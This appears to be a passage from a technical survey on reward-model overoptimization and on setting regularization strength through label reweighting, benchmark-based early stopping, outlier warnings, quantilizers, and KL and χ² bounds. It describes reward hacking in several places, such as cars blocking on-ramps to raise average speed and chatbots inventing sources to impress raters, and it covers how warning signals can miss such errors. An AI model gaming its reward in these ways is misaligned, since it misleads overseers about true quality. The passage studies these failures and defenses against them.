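Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts were both approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

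Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was very unlikely to produce it (log-probability about −1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chatbot and gain only about 0.02 in mean proxy reward. Occasionally producing an extreme output, which works for heavy tails, therefore doesn't work here.

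This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, although both are small by the standards of 2026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also infer that the errors are light-tailed because the proxy scores are. This inference could fail if heavy tails in the true reward and the error canceled each other out, which they consider unlikely.

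Training might also never find the bad policies that the theorem shows exist. In the first row of the table, the base policy produces an output above the threshold once in a billion samples, so ordinary training would probably never encounter one. If it did, the enormous score would be easy to spot. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement.

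They are less optimistic about holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The target limits how much the true reward can rise, while a heavy-tailed proxy can keep rising as the policy finds more extreme errors. They suggest the policy would sacrifice quality to exploit those errors, but they support this with an informal model rather than a proof.

Developers can prevent the problem completely by capping the reward. This is sensible when extreme scores are always mistakes, but it can create new errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, capping a trading system's profits and losses in its reward would remove its incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the caps.

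Light-tailed errors do not prevent ordinary overoptimization. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because the errors depended on the true reward. In their example, the true reward is standard normal. When it is between −1 and 1, the proxy adds normal noise with variance 4, and otherwise the proxy is exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet many high proxy scores come from mediocre outputs with large positive noise, so the mean true reward of outputs above a proxy threshold falls from about 0.74 at a threshold of 1 to about 0.34 at a threshold of 3. As the threshold keeps rising, the mean eventually climbs towards 1, not to zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because mediocre outputs with a true reward near 1 need the least noise to pass. With independent normal noise,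 it would instead grow without limit.

The example with normal scores has dependent errors too. The proxy exceeds the average true reward by k·u², which is light-tailed but grows with the score. Measuring the proxy's tail would not help a developer choose between λ = 5 and λ = 1, because the scores have the same normal distribution whether k is 0.1 or 0.5.

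## How far can a few true labels or a warning signal stand in?

A few true labels can distinguish cases that look identical in any amount of proxy data. In the earlier example, a reply with proxy score u has an average true reward of u − k·u², and the best λ is 5 if k = 0.1 but 1 if k = 0.5. At λ = 5, the tuned policy's average true reward is 2.4 in the first case and −8 in the second, so a rater could tell which case holds by judging ten of its replies. But developers often have labels only for replies from the base policy, which almost never produces a reply with a score of 5.

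### Labels on base-policy replies

Suppose raters give a true reward to each of n replies from the base policy. The developer can use these labels to estimate the average true reward at strength λ by *reweighting*, which multiplies each label by the ratio of the reply's probability under the tuned policy to its probability under the base policy. If the base policy's scores are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the ratio is

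w(u) = exp( λu − λ²/2 ).

The weighted average is right on average, but a few high-scoring replies get nearly all the weight. Suppose each label contains independent noise with variance σ². The noise adds σ² · E[w²]/n to the variance of the weighted average, and E[w²] = exp(λ²). With n labels on the tuned policy's own replies, it would add only σ²/n. The base-policy labels are therefore worth about

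n · exp(−λ²)

labels from the tuned policy. Statisticians call this number the *effective sample size*.

| λ | KL (nats) | Worth of 1,000 base-policy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 368 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | effectively none |

The highest score among 1,000 base-policy replies is typically about 3.2. At λ = 5, about 96% of the tuned policy's replies would score higher than that, so raters who labeled the 1,000 would have judged no replies that score as high. The usual estimate of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², can hide this because it can't fall below 1, even when all the labels together are worth far less than one label on a reply from the tuned policy.

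For the KL-regularized policy with normal scores, the KL divergence is λ²/2, so each extra nat divides the effective number of labels by e² ≈ 7.4. Quantilizers and best-of-n keep a larger effective number at the same KL divergence because they cap how much more likely any reply can become. A quantilizer with a clean cutoff gives equal weight to the top fraction q of N labels, so the effective number is qN, or N · exp(−KL). No policy at the same KL divergence can have a larger effective number, because the average of w under the tuned policy is at least exp(KL). For best-of-n, the effective number is N(2n − 1)/n². At 3.17 nats, 1,000 labels are equivalent to 42 for a quantilizer, 31 for best-of-64 and fewer than 2 for the KL-regularized policy.

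HedgeTune reweights paired rewards in this way, so the amount of data it needs also grows quickly. With 12,600 pairs for one prompt, reweighting for best-of-1,000 leaves the equivalent of about 25 pairs.

### Labels from the optimized policy

Raters can avoid this loss by judging replies from the tuned policy itself. A hundred such labels count in full at the λ where they were collected, whatever that λ is. If the developer reuses them at a λ one unit away, they are only as informative as 37 new labels, and at two units away they are only as informative as 2. A search from λ = 0 to λ = 5 therefore needs new labels at almost every step.

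Suppose the developer raises λ one unit at a time and collects 100 labels at each step, again with a noise variance of 1. If k = 0.5, the true gain is 0.5 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 2. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so the developer would probably notice the fall and go back, without running the policy at λ = 5. If k = 0.1, the gain keeps rising, but only from 2.4 to 2.5 between λ = 4 and λ = 5. The developer would need about 830 labels at each setting for that difference to reach two standard errors. The extra labels are hardly worth collecting, because choosing the wrong one of the two settings lowers the true gain by only 0.1.

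A policy has to act before anyone can label its actions with the true reward. Raters can read a chatbot's replies before any customer does, but the developer of a trading system may learn the true reward only after losing money. Changing λ in small steps limits the damage if the new policy is worse, but some damage is still possible.

Rare failures take more labels to detect. If raters check 300 replies and find no invented sources, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of replies contain one. That could still mean up to about 10,000 replies with invented sources in every million.

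New labels from the same raters can also repeat their earlier mistakes, because optimization produces replies that impress those raters. Correcting the proxy requires labels from a more careful process, perhaps one in which raters look up each source, which makes each label more expensive.

### What an assumed shape buys

A developer who knows how true reward depends on the proxy score can extrapolate from base-policy labels. Suppose the true reward is known to be u − k·u² plus an unknown constant, and each label has noise with variance 1. Least squares estimates k with a standard error of

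1/√( n · Var(u²) ) = 1/√(2n),

because u² has variance 2 when u is standard normal. With 1,000 labels the standard error is 0.022, and a 95% interval extends about 0.044 on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.1, then k is between 0.056 and 0.144, and the best λ, 1/(2k), is between about 3.5 and 8.9.

This range is wide, but reweighting alone could not have produced a useful one, because the same 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 0.005 at λ = 3.5. The extrapolation depends on the curve keeping the same shape where there are no labels.

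A cautious developer would stay near the lower end of the range, because if the true k is 0.1, λ = 3.5 gets 91% of the best possible gain and λ = 8.9 gets only 39%.

The developer can also learn more from the same number of labels by using proxy scores, which take little compute, to choose which replies to label. Among 190,000 base-policy replies, about 250 score above 3 and about 250 score below −3. Labeling those, plus 500 replies with scores near zero, would cut the standard error to about 0.0057 and narrow the range for the best λ to 4.5 to 5.6.

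All of this fails if the assumed shape is wrong outside the range of the labeled scores. Suppose the quadratic holds up to a score of 3.5, but every reply above that contains invented facts and has a true reward of −5. A random sample of 1,000 base-policy replies would include no such reply about four times out of five. The quadratic would then fit the labels well, and the developer might choose λ = 5, where 93% of replies score above 3.5. Even at the cautious choice of λ = 3.5, half the replies would score above 3.5. The sample chosen for extreme scores would include about 43 of the bad replies and reveal the problem, but it would probably miss a similar change that began at a score of 5.

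Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve is a better-supported assumption of this kind, because it predicted results well beyond the data it came from. But those results involved only one kind of proxy error and were scored by one kind of gold model.

### Falling benchmark scores

Developers who can't pay for labels at every step can watch a benchmark instead. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud platforms where many customers fine-tune models on shared processors. The platform tests each model at regular intervals, stops the run after two consecutive falls in its benchmark score, and keeps the best saved version. Stopping a run limits how far the policy moves from its base model, so the rule is a way to choose regularization strength.

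All their runs are simulated. In the main experiment, about 80% of the 200 jobs optimize a learned reward. In roughly 60% of those, the benchmark score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then falls, a pattern modelled on the results of Gao and colleagues. In the others, the score rises until the end, apart from noise. The scheduling rules have no access to the labels showing which runs are which.

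| Stopping rule | Stops that were correct | Overoptimized runs stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in benchmark score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point in every reward-optimization run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The denominator in the last column must also include other fine-tuning jobs, although Zhang and colleagues describe the column as the share of healthy reward-optimization runs that a rule stops. The fixed-point rule stops all of those runs, so its rate would be 100% if only they were counted. Among healthy reward-optimization runs alone, EvalStop's rate works out to about 2.3%, which is still low.

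The training-loss rule stops a run when the loss improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints. On reward-optimization runs, it was correct no more often than stopping at random. This result is built into the simulator, which makes the loss level off at the same stage of training in both kinds of run. Real losses might be somewhat more informative, but a loss computed from the proxy can level off because training has converged, so a plateau is weak evidence that true reward has begun to fall.

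EvalStop treats the benchmark as the truth, and its threshold of two falls in the score comes from the simulator. Stopping after one fall ended 127 jobs, after two falls 93, after three 57 and after four only 2. The right threshold depends on how often the platform runs the benchmark. Two falls worked well when the benchmark ran every 15% of training, but when it ran every 30%, they came too late to save even 1% of planned computing time.

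The rule's accuracy also depends on the noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, 91% of stops were correct and the rule caught 89% of overoptimized runs. At 0.12, these figures were 81% and 70%. The simulated noise is independent from one test to the next, and Zhang and colleagues expect more false alarms when noise is not independent. A healthy run that levels off would also cause false alarms, because if only independent noise remains, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice. The harm would be small, because the platform keeps the best version.

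Errors that the benchmark doesn't measure are a more serious problem. A chatbot that starts inventing sources may still score as well on a mathematics test. Suppose 60% of runs are overoptimized. If the simulated detection rates applied to all overoptimized runs, a run that finished without an alarm would have about a 1% chance of being overoptimized. If one in ten overoptimized runs had an error that didn't affect the benchmark score, the chance would be 14%. Changing the threshold would not fix this. Zhang and colleagues say that the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs, which would also show how often benchmark scores fall at all.

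### Unusual replies as a warning

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for a warning in the replies instead. Their reward model has an *information bottleneck*: it represents each reply as a vector, and training penalizes it for keeping information that doesn't help predict human preferences. They then measure how unusual the tuned policy's replies are:

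1. Compute the vectors for replies from the base policy, and find their mean μ and covariance Σ.
2. For each reply from the tuned policy, with vector s, compute D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). The square root, D, is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where ordinary replies vary little.
3. Flag the reply if D² is so large that a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance would exceed it less than 1% of the time.
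4. Report the share of replies flagged.

Miao and colleagues found that the share of outlier replies stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when they optimized a policy against an ordinary reward model. They gave GPT-4 a list of known ways to exploit the reward, such as excessive caution, repetition and missing the point of the question, and asked it to identify replies that did so. Across four language models and fifteen sets of prompts, the replies GPT-4 identified were consistently outliers, while the tuned policies' other replies stayed close to the base policy's. Miao and colleagues therefore recommend using the share of outliers to tune settings and decide when to stop training.

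The 1% cutoff needs no true rewards, because it only sets how often an ordinary reply raises a false alarm. That rate is approximate, since the method discards the more extreme base-policy replies to make the rest look more normal. A developer also has to decide what share of outliers is high enough to stop training, and the cutoff doesn't help with that.

The example with normal scores shows why. If the score itself is the only feature, the test flags scores above 2.58 or below −2.58. It flags 1% of replies from the base policy, 6% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 5, whatever the value of k, so the share of outliers here only measures distance from the base policy. The developer should stop when 6% of replies are flagged if k = 0.5, but when 99% are flagged if k = 0.1.

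The warning can do better than that only if bad replies are unusual in ways that good ones aren't. Miao and colleagues found evidence that this is true for their reward model and the patterns GPT-4 looked for. It wasn't reliably true for an ordinary reward model, whose outliers included many normal replies, and it didn't hold with simpler measures of distance. The developer therefore needs judgments of some replies to learn whether the warning works for a given reward model. Miao and colleagues got theirs from GPT-4.

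There is less reason to trust the warning signal with a new kind of error. In the main experiments, the reward models all learned from the same two sets of human preferences, about helpfulness and harmlessness. If no reply in those sets cited a source, citing one never helped predict a preference, and nothing in training pushed the models to represent citations. A reply with an invented source might then not trigger the warning.

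Miao and colleagues also subtract γ·D from the reward during training, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With Llama2-7B and the same bottleneck reward model, this penalty won 57% of comparisons against a KL penalty on helpfulness prompts and lost 13%, with GPT-4 as the judge. On harmlessness prompts it won 30% and lost 24%. This is good evidence that penalizing distance in a well-chosen space works better than penalizing KL divergence. However, γ still has to be chosen, and picking the value with the fewest outliers would tend to favour the largest one tested, since the penalty discourages outliers directly.

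### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its members disagree, which misses errors they share. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead measure how unfamiliar a reply is, using a single reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies from the base policy. The network should predict well on similar replies and badly on unusual ones. Their method, *caution*, subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each reply's reward, and best-of-n then picks the reply with the highest adjusted score.

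They tested it with a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems with known answers. The prediction network learned only from replies to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
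|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty not only prevented the decline but raised accuracy above the 79.3% peak that the reward model alone had reached with a smaller n. Some of the gain comes from formatting, however. The prompt requires the final answer in a fixed format, and Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most replies contain the right answer but some don't follow the format. A penalty on unfamiliar replies filters those out, but it would do little about a wrong answer in a familiar format.

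The researchers used correct answers to compare penalty weights. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. They conclude that the method doesn't need careful tuning, which is fair for weights of 0.6 and above on GSM8K. But on the other two test sets, the best of the three methods ignored the reward model. A developer who tuned the weight on GSM8K and then moved to BigBench-Hard would have needed correct answers for BigBench-Hard to discover that the reward was doing more harm than good.

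Designing the prediction network poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Picking the network with the lowest prediction error, the natural choice without true rewards, can reduce accuracy. In the reported tests, the full-sized networks had about half the error of the lightweight ones, but their accuracy at the largest n was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the lightweight ones. A network that predicts too well also predicts unusual replies well, so its error no longer warns of them.

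Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model where replies are normally distributed vectors and both rewards are linear. The proxy matches the true reward on familiar features, and the true reward doesn't depend on unfamiliar ones. The penalty weight has to be proportional to the size of the proxy's weights on unfamiliar features. A developer who had identified those features could read this size from the proxy, but only because the theorem assumes that unfamiliar features never raise the true reward.

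The model also leaves out overoptimization. Its errors act like independent normal noise, which slows the rise in true reward but never makes it fall the way it did on GSM8K. If the error has the same spread as the true reward, ordinary best-of-n gets 71% of the true reward that a perfect proxy would get, at every n. The theorem supports a penalty on unfamiliar features when they add noise, but it doesn't give a weight for other kinds of error.

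### A robot with three kinds of error

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one setting works for several kinds of error. They used a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At each decision, the policy proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each and scores it for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. All the experiments were simulated, so the researchers could rescore each chosen sequence with a correct simulator and record whether the robot finished its task safely.

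They gave the predicting simulator three faults. One added random errors of about 10 cm to object positions, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They tried soft best-of-n, which chooses at random but favors high scores, at several strengths. They call the strength β, but it corresponds to λ here, with larger values meaning harder optimization. The table gives the share of episodes completed safely, followed by the share with a safety violation, for 60 tasks with ten attempts each.

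| Fault in the simulator | Always take the highest score | A softer setting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | λ = 2: 45.8%, 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | λ = 16: 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | λ = 8: 52.2%, 7.2% |

Without any selection, the policy completed 43.8% of episodes safely and had violations in 10.3%. No single λ was best on both measures under every fault. Khattar and colleagues had already divided the scores by their typical spread among the candidates, a correction that needs no true rewards, but the useful settings still ranged from 2 to 16. The improvements are also uncertain, because none of the differences between the two columns reaches two standard errors if the episodes are independent.

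A stricter safety filter wouldn't solve the problem. In the test with errors in object positions, the filter accepted only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. Even so, 95 of the chosen movements violated a safety rule in the correct simulator when there were 5 candidates per decision, and 161 did when there were 75. With more candidates, it was more likely that an error in the faulty simulator would make a bad movement look good, and no threshold on that simulator's own predictions could remove those errors.

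They also tried using some true scores. For each fault in the arm's response, they scored the candidate movements in three tasks with the correct simulator and fitted new weights for safety and progress. They then tested the weights on the other 57 tasks, using soft selection in both cases. When the arm responded too strongly, the new weights raised safe completions slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%, and cut violations from 5.4% to 4.4%. When it responded too weakly, safe completions fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%, even though the labels were accurate and the fault was the same in both sets of tasks.

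## Can the strength be set from an assumed bound on the error?

A developer with no true labels and no reliable warning signal can instead assume a bound on the proxy's error, then use one of several rules to set the regularization strength from that assumption. Each rule requires the developer to supply a number, and some of these numbers are much easier to know than others.

### The quantilizer's cost bound

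Suppose that each reply a has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or positive and which the proxy reward leaves out. A quantilizer with fraction q makes no reply more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Writing Q for the quantilizer and E₀ for an average under the base policy, we get

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ ( π0(a)/q ) · c(a) = E₀[c]/q.

In her 2016 paper on quantilizers, Jessica Taylor proved a bound on average harm that doesn't require the developer to know which replies are harmful. In MIRI's summary, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as the base policy on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most a hundred times as much.

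To set q, the developer divides the expected cost under the base policy by the highest expected cost they will accept. Suppose a chatbot leaks a customer's personal details in one reply out of 1,000 under the base policy, and each leak has a cost of 1. The base cost is then 0.001. A developer who will accept 0.05 can set q = 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, which puts the chatbot about 3.9 nats from the base policy. The expected cost reaches 0.05 only if every leak is among the top 2% of replies by proxy reward.

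Best-of-n has a similar guarantee because its density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, never exceeds n. Best-of-50 therefore also keeps the expected cost to at most 0.05, with a distance of 2.9 nats.

No policy with the same guarantee gets more proxy reward than the quantilizer. The guarantee keeps expected cost within 1/q times its base value for every possible cost function. This includes functions that assign a cost to only one reply, so no reply can have more than 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer gets the most proxy reward within these limits because it gives the highest-scoring reply as much probability as allowed, then does the same down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

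The tolerance of 0.05 was a judgment, but a developer who can state the hidden cost in points of proxy reward doesn't need one. Let h be the base policy's expected hidden cost in those units. In the guarantee that Carey uses, the quantilizer's true reward is at least

E_Q[r] − h/q.

Lowering q raises both terms. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition on the cutoff score s: the base policy's scores must exceed s by h on average, counting any score below s as an excess of zero. At this q, the guaranteed true reward is exactly s. For proxy scores with mean 0 and variance 1 and a normal distribution, the results are:

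| Base policy's hidden cost h | Best q | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

All this assumes that the proxy never leaves out anything good. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden part of the true reward can be positive, up to some limit g:

E_Q[r] − ( h + (1 − q)·g ) / q.

With h = 0.001 and q = 0.02, the possible loss is 0.05 if g = 0 but 4.95 if g = 0.1. The base policy's average cost might be small only because a large benefit nearly offsets a slightly larger cost, and the quantilizer could keep the cost while losing the benefit. MIRI describes the same weakness, warning that quantilizers do poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

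Carey shows that only the base policy has any guarantee if the hidden part has no upper or lower limit. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either the base policy or full optimization, never from a quantilizer in between. So a developer needs to know the direction of the proxy's errors before choosing q.

Carey tested quantilizers on a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, agents that fully optimized the proxy did badly on the true reward, and quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation for the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball. The pinball data set had 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games, and errors in learning from so few examples may have mattered more than the bound.

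### Catastrophes missing from the record

A developer would naturally estimate the base cost from a log of the base policy's past behavior. If 10,000 logged replies contain no leak, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the policy's replies leak anything, which is useful evidence about ordinary mishaps.

The clean record puts a much looser bound on the expected cost of catastrophes, if each is 1,000 times as bad as a leak. It is compatible with an expected cost of 0.3 from catastrophes, which a quantilizer with q = 0.02 could raise to 15. To show that the base policy's expected cost from catastrophes is below 0.001, the developer would need about three million replies without a catastrophe.

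MIRI suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. People have long experience of what goes wrong when humans act, so they may be able to judge the expected harm from this distribution better than the expected harm from a new system. But a developer usually has only a trained imitation of the human distribution. If the imitation makes a harmful action ten times too likely, the quantilizer's bound on that action's probability is also ten times too high.

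### Repeated decisions

Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 replies a day, each from a quantilizer with q = 0.02. If the leaks add up across replies, the base policy leaks details about once a day and the quantilizer at most about 50 times. The ratio is still 50, but the developer has to set the tolerance for the whole day.

The ratio can be far larger when the cost depends on a combination of replies. For example, a leak might require ten consecutive replies, each containing one harmless piece of a customer's record. Independent quantilizers can make each piece 1/q times as likely, and the whole sequence (1/q)¹⁰ times as likely, which is a factor of 1,024 even at q = 0.5. To keep the factor at 50, the developer would have to raise q to 0.68 for ten replies and to 0.96 for a hundred, which leaves little room for optimization.

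The developer could instead rank whole ten-reply conversations by their total proxy score and sample from the top 2%. If the ten scores are independent and normal with variance 1, the average total is 7.7, compared with 5.3 for ten separate quantilizers with q = 0.68. Both methods make any sequence at most 50 times as likely as under the base policy. But the system must generate and score complete conversations before choosing one, and the developer must know the base policy's expected cost per conversation.

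### One nat of KL divergence

A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare harms. Suppose a harmful event has probability p under the base policy, and the optimizer raises it to p′. The optimizer uses the least KL divergence by leaving the relative probabilities unchanged among harmful replies and among harmless ones. The distance is then

p′ · log( p′/p ) + (1 − p′) · log( (1 − p′)/(1 − p) ).

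With p = 0.001 and p′ = 0.22, this is about 1.19 − 0.19 = 1.00 nats. A budget of one nat therefore allows the chatbot to cause harm in 22% of its replies.

A quantilizer with a clean cutoff is log(1/q) nats from the base policy, so one nat corresponds to q = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. The probability of harm is then at most 0.001/0.37 ≈ 0.0027. The gap is even wider for rarer events:

| Base probability of harm | Maximum with a budget of 1 nat | Maximum with a quantilizer at 1 nat |
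|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 0.27% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.00000027% |

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so making a one-in-a-billion event fairly common increases the divergence only about three times as much per unit of new probability as doing the same for a one-in-a-thousand event. To get the quantilizer's limit of 0.27% from a KL budget in the first row, the developer would have to cut the budget to 0.001 nats, which would also prevent almost all useful optimization.

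These figures are worst cases, because an optimizer would use the whole budget this way only if the proxy rewarded the harmful replies enough. If every harmless reply had the same score, the harmful ones would need to score about 5.6β higher to reach 22%. Still, the problem may also arise outside contrived examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation for why optimization should produce unusual policies with high proxy reward and low true reward even at a moderate KL divergence. It proposes changing the base policy from an ordinary imitation to one that asks for help when it is uncertain.

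### A KL penalty as protection against altered rewards

A KL penalty does come with a guarantee of its own, which Brekelmans and colleagues describe as robustness to a set of altered rewards. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of reply a. Suppose that

E₀[ exp( Δ/β ) ] ≤ 1.

Then for every policy π,

E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

To prove this, let π* be the distribution proportional to π0(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β), and let S be the average in the condition. The KL divergence from π to π* can't be negative, and writing it out gives

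KL(π ‖ π0) − E_π[Δ]/β + log S ≥ 0.

Since S is at most 1, log S is at most zero, so the average overstatement E_π[Δ] is no more than β · KL(π ‖ π0). The two are equal when Δ = β · log(π/π0). The ordinary KL-regularized objective is therefore the worst-case true reward over this set, and β sets the size of the set.

In the example with three replies, A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 2, the worst case for the tuned policy is that every reply has a true reward of 0.62, so the proxy overstates C by 1.38 and understates A by 0.62. At β = 0.5, the worst case is a true reward of 1.06 for every reply, so the set allows the proxy to overstate C by only 0.94. In both worst cases, the true rewards are equal and give no reason to prefer one reply to another.

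To choose β this way, a developer must know the size of the proxy's errors under an exponential average, which gives enormous weight to rare, large overstatements. A reply with base probability p can have an overstatement of at most β · log(1/p). For a reply that occurs once in 1,000, this limit is 6.9β, so an overstatement of 100 points requires β to be at least 14.5. The developer could subtract a constant from every proxy score to bring the error into the set at a smaller β, and this would leave the policy unchanged. But at β = 1 the constant would be about 93 points, and the guarantee would fall by the same amount. With heavy-tailed overstatements, as in catastrophic Goodhart, the average is infinite and no constant is enough.

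A simpler assumption is that the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every possible reply. No penalty is then needed, because the reply with the highest proxy reward is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reject this assumption in *Correlated Proxies* because in many realistic cases the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

### Correlated proxies

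Laidlaw and colleagues assume instead that the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, and they call such a proxy a *correlated proxy*. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing a correlated proxy results in lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy optimized for average speed has the self-driving cars block the on-ramps to a highway, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

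Their bound uses the *χ² divergence*, which is the average of π/π0 under the new policy, minus one. Let κ be the correlation, t the true reward, and σ_t and σ_r the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

( E_π[t] − E₀[t] )/σ_t ≥ (1/κ) · [ ( E_π[r] − E₀[r] )/σ_r − √( (1 − κ²) · χ² ) ].

The proof rescales both rewards to z_r and z_t, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The difference z_r − κ·z_t has mean 0 and variance 1 − κ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at divergence χ² changes the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the mean of z_r can exceed κ times the mean of z_t by at most √((1 − κ²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

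Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing

E_π[r] − w · √χ², with w = σ_r · √(1 − κ²).

The developer can measure σ_r from proxy scores but has to assume a value for the correlation κ. The penalty weight w is 0.14σ_r for κ = 0.99, 0.44σ_r for κ = 0.9 and 0.87σ_r for κ = 0.5. Below κ = 0.5, w barely changes, but the largest gain that could be guaranteed for a given χ² keeps shrinking. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain, in units of σ_t, can't exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − κ²))/κ. The factor multiplying √χ² is 0.63 for κ = 0.9 and 0.27 for κ = 0.5.

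For the three replies, suppose again that only the short answer B is right, so the true reward is 1 for B and 0 for the others. The correlation between the true reward and the proxy is 0.49. The best policy under the χ² penalty gives B 57% of the time, C 43% of the time and never A. The bound guarantees that the share of right answers rises by at least 16 percentage points, and it actually rises by 27, from 30% to 57%. The best KL penalty reached only 38%. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 would reach 75%, so the χ² penalty isn't always the best choice.

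With an assumed correlation of 0.9, the same calculation produces a chatbot that always gives the confident reply C and is never right. The two calculations use the same proxy scores and base policy and differ only in the assumed correlation.

The bound can also choose λ for the ordinary KL-regularized policy. In the earlier example, a reply with proxy score u has an average true reward of u − k·u². If the proxy determines the true reward exactly, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 2k²), which is 0.99 for k = 0.1 and 0.82 for k = 0.5. At strength λ, the χ² divergence is exp(λ²) − 1. Maximizing the bound then gives:

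| k | Correlation | λ with the highest guarantee | Guaranteed gain | True gain at that λ | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

This number alone is enough to distinguish the two cases. The rule is conservative when k = 0.1 because it allows for every true reward with a correlation of 0.99, including some that would fall much faster than this one at high scores.

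A developer might estimate κ by labeling replies from the base policy, but the sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose the correlation is 0.99 for ordinary replies, whose true reward has variance 1, and one reply in 10,000 has a true reward of −1,000. These rare replies add about 100 to the variance, and the real correlation falls to about 0.1. A random sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so the developer would probably still estimate 0.99. If the raters are easily impressed, the developer would also be estimating the proxy's correlation with their opinions rather than with the true reward.

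Knowing κ doesn't always make a guaranteed improvement possible. For a single prompt, the bound always guarantees some improvement from a small shift towards higher-scoring replies. But for every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the bound never rises above zero, even though some policy improves both rewards. In these cases, part of the proxy's variation is between situations the agent can't choose. The developer can at least tell when the bound stays at or below zero, because everything in it except the unit σ_t depends only on the proxy, the divergence and κ.

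### Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments

In tasks with many steps, the bound applies to the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. A penalty on the actions alone isn't enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

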